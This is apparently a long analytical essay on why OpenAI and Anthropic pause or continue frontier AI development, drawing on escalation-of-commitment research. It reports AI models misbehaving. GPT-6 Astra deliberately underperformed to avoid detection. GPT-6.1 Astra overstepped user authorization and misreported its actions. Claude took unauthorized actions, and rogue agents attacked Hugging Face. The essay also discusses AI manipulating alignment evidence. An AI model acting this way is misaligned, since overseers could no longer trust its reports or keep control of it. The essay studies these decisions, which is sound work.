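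Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only after meeting set criteria. Some of the riskier training was still on hold in September, so it was presumably on hold when Anthropic said in August that no pause was necessary. This doesn't contradict the August statement, which concerned Anthropic's most capable models as a whole rather than particular kinds of training, but the statement gave outsiders a poor idea of what the company was doing.

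### One Astra released, the next one shelved

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The version of the framework adopted in April 2025 required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI moved Astra into its most secure environments and kept many other tasks paused until they could meet the new requirements. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework.

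OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and said it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity. Those protections mainly address misuse and unauthorized action. The evidence on alignment was less reassuring. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI's finding that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In adversarial tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming.

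Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to expand on the limits of its alignment tests, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is the right lesson to draw from tests that found no failures, but OpenAI added it after customers already had the model.

OpenAI's next decision, about GPT-6.1 Astra, went the other way. The company had planned to launch the model in October. People expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety,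 said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what the user had authorized and the other of whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

This is the clearest case of a company giving up a release over alignment, and it is what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode. The evidence was probably easier to act on than usual because the company could compare two similar models on the same tests. In experiments by Bowen and by Hantula and Bragger, people also persisted less when they had a standard for judging results.

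But a standard that depends on the previous model can drift. If OpenAI compares each model with the last one it released, GPT-6 Astra's harder-to-monitor reasoning becomes the new point of comparison, much as each O-ring burn that NASA accepted did. OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than it might have, because it had launched three other models that month and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Only the results on the same two evaluations could show whether OpenAI had removed the cause of the problem before releasing the successor.

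### A six-week delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to at least January. This was one of several separate decisions, though some headlines called it a delay to the model's release. Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

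Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its programs for detecting misuse were not good enough. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

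Amodei considers the delay very substantial, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how quickly AI might advance, think it will change little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports their estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Anthropic will keep doing research during the delay and can presumably use what it learns when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

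By the same modelling, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones would have a larger effect. If the company kept the wait in place throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Repeated short delays seem to matter more than a single longer one.

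The estimate measures time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive, though, and Anthropic delayed in order to do specific work. Six weeks would be very valuable if that work prevented the theft of the model or revealed a fault in its training, so who is doing it may matter most. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

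Anthropic kept its investors' confidence despite the delay. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would do. It is harder to judge what else Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time and computing power on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. Outsiders cannot check either suggestion without the training schedule.

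Amodei argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz is less sure, accepting that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but not always, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

### Misuse and alignment

The decisions differ in what the companies were worried about and in how they responded.

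| Decision | Main concern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Alignment | Went ahead, then withdrew it |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Misuse | Released with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Alignment | Went ahead, with a report on sabotage |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, early July 2026 | Alignment | Resumed after repairs |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Alignment and security | Halted for two weeks, largest run held longer |
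| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Misuse and alignment | Released with added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment | Cancelled the release |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | Alignment and theft | Delayed at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's general releases, November 2026 | Misuse | Delayed until detection improves |

The companies went ahead without major new safeguards three times, and all three cases concerned alignment. When they were worried about misuse, they always added protection or waited. One reason may be that both companies had written down levels of dangerous capability in advance and a safeguard for each. They had fewer such rules for alignment, and staff had to decide how much weight to give a tester's unease or an odd log entry. Misuse is also easier to guard against without changing the model, since a company can screen what people ask it to do.

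Both companies also became more cautious about alignment after July 2026. They may have learned from the break-in, or the evidence may have become harder to dismiss. In the second case, their caution would be weaker evidence of how they would handle a doubtful case. The nine decisions in the table, some of which influenced each other, aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Every halt in the table was partial or temporary, and none called into question the plan to delegate alignment research to AI. After listing the measures at both companies, Axios wrote in August that "neither is stopping". No company has yet had to announce whether alignment research done mostly by AI was good enough to justify training a successor. The record shows how the companies behave when a particular model or training run worries them, which is an easier test than judging that research.

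### Are the companies learning?

Barkett and colleagues propose that policy changes suggest learning when they follow safety findings and normalization when they follow rivals' moves. They also expect learning to make thresholds stronger or more precise, and normalization to make the language more permissive and entrench clauses that let a company adjust to rivals. They call this a partial test and propose applying it to the full public history of the companies' policies, of which six changes are only a small part.

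| Change | What lay behind it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) | Rivals' possible moves | Looser |
| OpenAI makes bad behaviour grounds for blocking a launch (May 2025) | The GPT-4o update | Stricter |
| Anthropic stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Unclear | Looser |
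| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone (February 2026) | Rivals, lack of regulation, unclear thresholds | Looser |
| OpenAI requires wider monitoring, and a pause after unresolved serious alerts (August 2026) | The break-in and Astra's abilities | Stricter |
| Anthropic requires better alignment and security before pretraining (November 2026) | No incident, by Amodei's account | Stricter |

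The first change comes from a clause that drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). The results fit the test fairly well, since both changes that followed a safety problem made the rules stricter and both that referred to rivals made them looser. But OpenAI made both changes that followed a safety problem, while each company made one of the two that referred to rivals. The test therefore gives evidence of learning only at OpenAI and of normalization at both companies. Anthropic's one stricter rule followed no incident, so it doesn't count as learning under this test, though it is hardly normalization either.

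The companies' stricter rules mostly govern how they work, such as what to monitor and when to block a launch. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's dropped promise both weakened commitments that could have forced a company to hold back while its rivals continued. A company that learns in this way could become much better at running a delegated alignment plan and less likely to abandon it. Anthropic's higher standard for pretraining is the main exception to this pattern, but the company can change that standard whenever it chooses.

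The test is imperfect because it depends partly on the reasons companies give, and a company would rather cite a safety finding than a rival's launch. Timing alone can't show why a company changed its policy, because rivals launch models so often. If they made a notable release every three weeks on average, at random times, there would be a 76% chance of at least one in the 30 days before any given policy change (1 − e^(−30/21)).

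Safety findings and competition can each lead a company to tighten or loosen its safety practices. A finding can lead a company to loosen a rule if it shows that the company is about to break that rule. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework when a model reached the level at which the old version called for a halt, so the rewrite counts as learning only if the new rules are at least as demanding. Rivals can also push each other to be more careful. OpenAI announced its pause in August, and two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own. Amodei hopes for this kind of influence, and a test that treats every response to a competitor as normalization would miss it.

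### What stays inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

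Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report, but they don't show what most staff think, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

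Anthropic's point matters because some insiders want to reserve the strongest models for use inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but the models could still do research on their successors. A company that never released its best model could reach every decision point in a plan to delegate alignment to AI, and outsiders would see less of what it decided.

Outsiders already see little of AI companies' mishaps, which become public when they involve somebody else. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's agents. The Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Even after OpenAI published its full technical report on the break-in, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed some things.

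Companies can be slow to reveal cautious decisions too, as Anthropic was with its summer pauses, so the public record may understate how often they hold back. It almost certainly understates how often they go ahead after a doubtful result, because outsiders see no change when a company continues a training run. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access like its employees have, which could eventually fill some of these gaps.

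Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. This decision most resembles the one in a delegated alignment plan, but it is also among the least documented. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei doesn't name the model, describe the test results, or explain what would have persuaded the company not to deploy it at all.

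## Is it past commitment or present competition that keeps a company going?

When an AI company continues despite unclear evidence, outsiders can see what it did but have to guess why. Three explanations fit most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Their leaders may be attached to a course they chose years ago and have defended since. They may fear that rivals will go ahead anyway, and that if they stopped, they would lose their position and make nobody safer. Or they may have weighed the research and honestly concluded that the plan is working.

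All three could be true of the same company, and all lead to the same decision today, but their predictions differ when circumstances change.

| What changes | If past commitment drives the company | If fear of rivals drives it | If belief in the plan drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals verifiably slow down | It continues and finds new reasons | It slows down too | It continues, perhaps with less hurry |
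| Leaders with no part in the plan take over | It becomes more willing to stop | Nothing changes | It depends on what the new leaders believe |
| Another route to safety appears | It finds fault with the new route | It switches if the route is as fast, or if rivals switch too | It compares the two on their merits |
| Clearly bad results arrive | It explains them away | It admits the danger and continues | It loses confidence and stops |

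Outsiders may be able to check the last row soonest. A company that continues only because of its rivals doesn't need to believe its own systems are safe, so it can publish an alarming estimate and still continue. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic's current safety policy lets it call the industry's overall risk unacceptable in its regular Risk Reports and still proceed. Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report if the decision rests partly on how much risk Anthropic adds to what others are already causing. Reports that kept finding the risk low, whatever the tests showed, would count against the competition explanation.

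### The case against stopping alone

Amodei gave three reasons in November 2026 for not stopping. Only one, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, concerns rivals. The other two, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, would still apply if Anthropic had no competitors. By his account, then, Anthropic would probably keep building AI even without rivals, though more slowly.

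In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks the time gained by slowing down would be useful, but that a single company can do only part of the work. Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own. Limits on the pace of progress would require companies in democratic countries to act together, and some forms of cooperation are legally difficult without government help. Slowing AI progress worldwide would also require agreement with authoritarian governments.

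Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier while others went on. Jared Kaplan, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing alone and continuing, before it faced that choice.

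When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave biology as an example of the unclear thresholds that had made it hard to persuade others to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Some of the protections it had planned for later models were also more than any one company could provide. The research organization RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

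Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version of the policy, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and after initial dismay they concluded that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

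They also describe how the old rule could distort Anthropic's reading of the evidence. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced the company to take very expensive measures or pause, so it had a reason not to make that declaration. On this account, competition and biased judgement are not fully separate, because a company that fears falling behind has a motive to see less danger.

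### The case for stopping

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree with Amodei's conclusion. They want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

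So they take rivals seriously too, and if negotiations failed they would end up fairly close to Amodei. They disagree more about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. American companies might be able to do the work within their lead if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right the lead is too short and a deal is needed, however hard it is to get. The argument about China therefore depends mostly on how difficult alignment is, which the evidence leaves unclear.

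The proposal is weakest during the talks, when Chinese developers could keep working while the American lead shrank. It also appears to be meant for the whole American industry, so it doesn't cover what a single company should do if the others carry on. Williams and Freund argue that a company pausing alone would credibly signal that it thought the danger was serious, and might push governments to act. But Anthropic's experience with ambiguous results suggests that a company that can't show others why it is worried may not persuade them by stopping.

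Whether one company makes the world safer by stopping depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that a rival's system causes a catastrophe. If it continues, its example improves the rivals' practices and cuts that to 15%, but its own systems add an independent risk, x. The total risk is then

1 − 0.85 × (1 − x)

Continuing is safer as long as x is below about 6%. If the company's presence at the frontier also makes its rivals hurry, so that their risk falls only to 18%, that limit drops to about 2.4%. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism, arguing that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

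A company that argues competition justifies continuing has to estimate both its good influence on others and the danger of its own systems. People attached to the company would most like these two estimates to be favourable. Competition is real, but past commitment could bias the company's judgement of whether it justifies continuing.

A company can also stay in the race without leading it. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a trailing company can still pull others towards safer practice, though less powerfully. So a company could slow down by months without abandoning its purpose.

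### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while "it has quietly weakened its safety pledges", and they reject what they call its attempt to amass power for the greater good. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

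This is an accusation of ambition, rather than of attachment to a past choice, fear of rivals or belief in the plan. An ambitious company would continue even if its rivals stopped, and might go faster. The accusation is hard to test from outside, but the signatories' complaint about the pledges can be checked against the record. "Quietly" poorly describes the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better describes the relaxing of the rule on insider theft in May 2025.

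Warning about a danger while helping to create it is inconsistent only if staying out would reduce the danger. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company aims to show that careful building can succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. The signatories don't answer that argument in their short text or ask Anthropic to pause. They could hardly have agreed on a pause, since they include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. Some others, such as a co-founder of xAI, have worked for Anthropic's competitors.

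### What ties these companies to the plan

Most businesses that face competition could drop a failing project and remain much the same. Anthropic would find this harder. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former staff who spoke to Nolan. If Anthropic's leaders decided that careful building was not enough, they would have to accept that the company's reason for existing was mistaken, which would be much more painful than writing off a product.

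Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and Amodei writes that many later recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice. They probably started with a favourable opinion of the plan, and under the preference explanation of escalation they would be inclined to continue with it even though they didn't choose it. But they joined because they cared about safety, and some may care about it more than about the plan. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. A company's founding purpose can therefore produce determined dissenters as well as loyal staff.

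Money gives people a reason to continue that has little to do with past choices or rivals. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November. An employee who held $1 million of shares at the first day's close would have lost around $400,000 in just over a week. The value of equity depends on what the company does next, so it is not a sunk cost, and an owner who wants to protect it is not making an error of reasoning. But anyone who bought at the original price was already losing money, and according to prospect theory, people who see themselves as losing take more risks to recover their losses.

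Neither company has another plan ready. In the 2012 meta-analysis, people persisted less when they learned of other uses for their money, but an AI company has few other uses for its money. The AI Futures Project's alternative depends on governments, so no company can adopt it on its own the way a drug firm can switch to its next compound.

### What could loosen the tie

The companies' warnings may make it easier for them to stop. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A chief executive who has said such things in public could stop without seeming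 to contradict himself. If people trust leaders whose actions match their words, as Dorison and colleagues suppose, stopping might even increase their trust in him.

The warnings could also have the opposite effect. A company that has warned everyone about a danger may feel that it has done its duty. The signatories of the November statement also think that Anthropic's warnings help it sell itself. None of the escalation experiments described so far tests what happens when the people running a project also publicly predict disaster.

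Outside opposition also has an uncertain effect. Resistance made the administrators in Fox and Staw's study more committed to their policy. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Some of Anthropic's staff may have seen the protest as a reason to reconsider, and others as an attack to resist.

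When dissenters resign, a company loses people who might have argued for stopping. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 staff doubt the plan, and that 20% of the doubters leave each year but 5% of the others do. After two years the doubters' share of the remaining staff has fallen to 23%, though nobody has changed their mind. Leaders might reasonably but wrongly see this as growing confidence in the plan.

Employees who dissent without leaving may have more effect. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so it was less a revolt than a request their leaders were willing to support publicly. The letter suggests that many staff would welcome a slower pace if it applied to everybody, as the competition explanation predicts.

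### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders have changed what they say about stopping. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They wrote that the benefits were great, the cost was falling and more organizations were joining in, so stopping it might take something like a global surveillance regime. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than do it in a way that took away humanity's control over its future. The two positions are compatible, since someone can be willing to give something up and still doubt that others will. But the change in emphasis came from two of the people who chose OpenAI's course, which is some evidence that they are not simply defending that course.

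OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each one, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability.

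Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That pause and Anthropic's delay to pretraining show that companies that fear rivals can still pause briefly, but both are weaker evidence about long pauses.

The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. OpenAI seems to want the race to continue under rules.

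### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Almost no events have occurred that could show whether past commitment or present competition keeps a company going. No company has stopped in a way its rivals could verify, so nobody knows whether they would stop too. Leaders have changed, but their successors usually already agreed with the plan, so a company might carry on under new leaders because of belief, competition or a biased choice of successor.

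According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky argued for dropping Anthropic's old commitments and had not been at the company when it made them. Self-justification would predict that a newcomer finds it easier to admit that an earlier policy was a mistake, and that is what happened. But he helped to undo the promise to pause, so his fresh view made Anthropic freer to continue. He was also not entirely new to the subject, because he had helped to develop the idea of such policies before he joined.

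Competition also determines which companies face the decision. A company that concluded in 2023 that AI could not solve alignment in time, and stopped, would not be at the frontier in 2026. The companies that remain are those whose leaders judged the evidence more favourably. Their optimism could come from good judgement, from luck in how their early results turned out, or from years of defending the plan. Asking executives whether they are sincere would do little to show which explanation is right, because someone with a biased view of the evidence would also sincerely believe in the plan.

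### What an agreement would not fix

If competition keeps companies going, they should be able to stop by agreeing to do so together. *Coordinated Pausing* describes how this might work. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have met set safety thresholds. In the simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

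The scheme removes much of the disadvantage of stopping, and so part of the temptation to play down bad results. But somebody still has to decide first that a model has failed. In the earlier example of three worrying findings, a company that gave each finding full weight estimated a 14% chance of misalignment, while one that discounted each slightly estimated 9.1%. Under an agreement to stop at 10%, the second company would continue and believe it had kept the agreement.

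OpenAI's proposal has the same gap. Companies could use perplexity to tell when a model had become more capable, but not whether the safeguards were good enough to let them go further. That judgement would rest on alignment research, much of it done by AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might also be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers hold the assessment to very high standards and consider that key evidence may be suspect. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Competition might explain why a company won't pause unless others do, but it is a much weaker reason for not checking the evidence more strictly, which a company could do on its own.

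Removing the bias would not be enough either if the competition remained. A company that interpreted its evidence perfectly could reach 14%, publish the figure, and train the next model anyway because it expected a rival to do so first if it waited.

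## What helps organizations stop in time?

Only agreements or laws could remove the pressure of competition, but a company can act alone to reduce its tendency to persist. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly in short experiments about imaginary businesses. Other researchers have traced how real projects ended.

### Setting a limit in advance

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several remedies in 1992. Business students chose which of two beers should get extra marketing money, learned that it was selling badly, and then divided a larger sum between the two. Some students first had to set minimum targets, knowing that missing them would mean a change of policy. These students put less money into the failing beer than students without targets did. Judging students on how they decided and making failure less threatening also helped.

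Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five remedies on senior executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. Having executives write their own rule at launch for dropping the product did little to reduce their bias toward keeping it. Committing them to an existing rule worked much better and was one of the two best remedies, but they still persisted more than a control group did.

A manager who likes a product may set a lenient limit for it, or may feel free to reinterpret a limit that they wrote. Either tendency would be a concern at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both write their own safety rules and have both changed them as a model came close to a limit. Rules from outside also need enforcement. Airline crews, for example, land after most unstable approaches despite written instructions to go around.

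A stop rule also needs a measurable trigger. Nobody can yet measure whether Agent N+1 is aligned, and scores on alignment tests make a poor trigger because agents can always try another method to raise them. A company could more easily measure how well its reviewers check the research by planting errors in papers for them to find, as Bowkis and colleagues proposed. It could promise not to train a successor unless its reviewers catch at least 80% of serious errors.

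The test would be imperfect, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than errors agents make unprompted. But unlike a rule about alignment itself, it would produce a number, and the company could run it before each decision.

### Who has to make the case

A numerical threshold still leaves room for argument if the rule doesn't say who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company plants 40 errors to test whether its reviewers catch at least 80%. If the company has to show that they do, the reviewers must find at least 37, because at the usual 95% confidence level, finding 36 would still be compatible with a true rate as low as 77%. If critics have to show that the reviewers fall short, the company can continue even if the reviewers find only 28. With any result from 28 to 36, the company could continue only in the second case.

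The company can shrink this disputed range by running a bigger test. With 400 hidden errors, the range would be 305 to 335, or about 76% to 84% of the errors instead of 70% to 90%. The company would have a good reason to pay for the bigger test if it had to make the case for proceeding, but a reason not to if it could proceed unless somebody proved it wrong.

The same principle can apply to judgements without a single clear number. In the earlier example of three worrying findings, careful readers could estimate the chance of misalignment at 14%, 3.9% or 3.4%, and the company had a rule to stop at 10%. If critics bear the burden of proof, the company continues, because two defensible estimates are below 10%. If the company bears it, the 14% estimate is enough to stop training until somebody finds out whether the three findings are independent.

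Taken literally, this rule would let any reviewer with an alarming theory halt the company forever. The company could avoid that by naming the reviewers in advance and agreeing with them on what evidence would settle a disagreement. The rule would still cause more unnecessary stops. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much worse a dangerous system would be than a delay.

None of the escalation experiments covered here tested a change in the burden of proof, so the evidence comes from individual cases. NASA's managers reversed the usual burden of proof on the evening before the Challenger launch, when they were most eager to fly. A company can therefore lose this protection when it needs it, unless someone who isn't under the same pressure can enforce it. Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are a more hopeful case, but Anthropic could add them without great sacrifice. When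 unclear evidence might have required a pause, Anthropic removed the requirement.

### Handing the decision to someone else

The other remedy that worked for the executives was having a new person decide whether to stop, which did slightly better than the rule fixed in advance.

In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) got a different result from 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. With the firm's help, they wrote a case that its staff would recognize. A division had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had spent $60,000, but the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants, acting as general manager, could stop or spend the remaining $40,000 on a 20% chance of making the sale and recovering the full $100,000.

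Half the participants imagined that they had approved the original spending, and half that a predecessor had. In each group, half read that the decision had shown good judgement despite the result, and half that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. Everyone then chose whether to continue and gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the money.

| Who approved the spending | Feedback | Chose to continue | Lowest acceptable chance of success (average) |
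|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reassurance | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The participant | Blame | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor | Reassurance | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor | Blame | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Overall, half of the people responsible for the spending continued it, compared with 45% of the newcomers. Barton and colleagues concluded that replacing managers may not be worth the disruption, and that a firm could instead keep the original managers and emphasize how badly things had gone.

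Their advice goes too far, because it isn't always better for fewer people to continue. Spending $40,000 to recover $100,000 is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40%. The newcomers judged best by this measure, since the lowest chance they would accept averaged almost exactly 40%, whatever feedback they read. Reassured managers would accept chances below 40%, while blamed managers would turn down a 45% chance.

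Nearly half of the newcomers took a 20% gamble that their stated limits should mostly have ruled out. The averages also omit 18 people who wouldn't name a figure, 14 of whom would continue whatever the odds. And the participants only imagined having approved the spending, which is a weaker commitment than having chosen a plan and defended it for years.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* supports the case for newcomers. Participants were more likely to keep investing after making the first decision themselves than after a computer had made it for them, even when they knew the computer had made the best possible choice. They also made less profitable decisions about investments they had started. The responsibility effect remained after the researchers controlled for which option each person preferred, which weakens the argument of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that preferences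 account for all of it, though preferences can still matter. It is less clear how long the benefit of a handover lasts, because Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found no evidence in their first experiment in 2022 that it was stable.

The choice of newcomer also matters. Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky found that people who felt a psychological connection to the first decision-maker invested more in that person's failing programme, even when it cost them money. They recommend a completely unrelated outsider over an insider with ties to the old boss, according to Kellogg (2009), the business school where Galinsky taught.

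This advice is hard for an AI company to follow. Few people understand alignment research well enough to judge it, and many of them have worked at one of the leading companies, own shares in one, or trained with people who work at one. An outsider with no such ties may have to rely on the company's own staff to explain the evidence.

A company could instead have outsiders decide whether the evidence meets a standard, such as the 80% in the example above, while its leaders decide what to do about it. If the outsiders' finding favored stopping, the leaders would have to overrule it to continue, which is harder to do quietly than interpreting the evidence generously.

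### Judging people by how they decided

A manager whose career depends on a project's outcome has a reason to gamble on rescuing it when it is failing, because stopping makes the failure certain. Judging managers by the quality of their reasoning should remove that reason. Simonson and Staw found that people judged this way persisted less, and that holding people responsible for results tended to make them persist more.

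FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat the study, published in 2021, and records it as a failure. The researchers first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a larger experiment that made participants feel more strongly accountable. Neither kind of accountability had any effect in either experiment. The result on minimum targets is unaffected because the new experiments did not test it.

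Results on making failure less threatening also conflict. Simonson and Staw found that it reduced persistence, but the reassured managers at the engineering firm persisted more. The kind of reassurance may explain the difference. Barton and colleagues' participants read that the original decision had shown good judgement, which could easily suggest that the project was still sound. An organization can promise a manager that stopping won't hurt their career without praising the project.

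An AI company could promise its alignment researchers that they would keep their jobs, pay and computing power if their results helped to end the plan to rely on AI to solve alignment. At present, a researcher who shows that the plan is failing may be arguing for the end of their own project, and their shares would probably lose value too. No experiment shows that such a promise would change the company's decision, but it might bring out evidence that people would otherwise keep to themselves.

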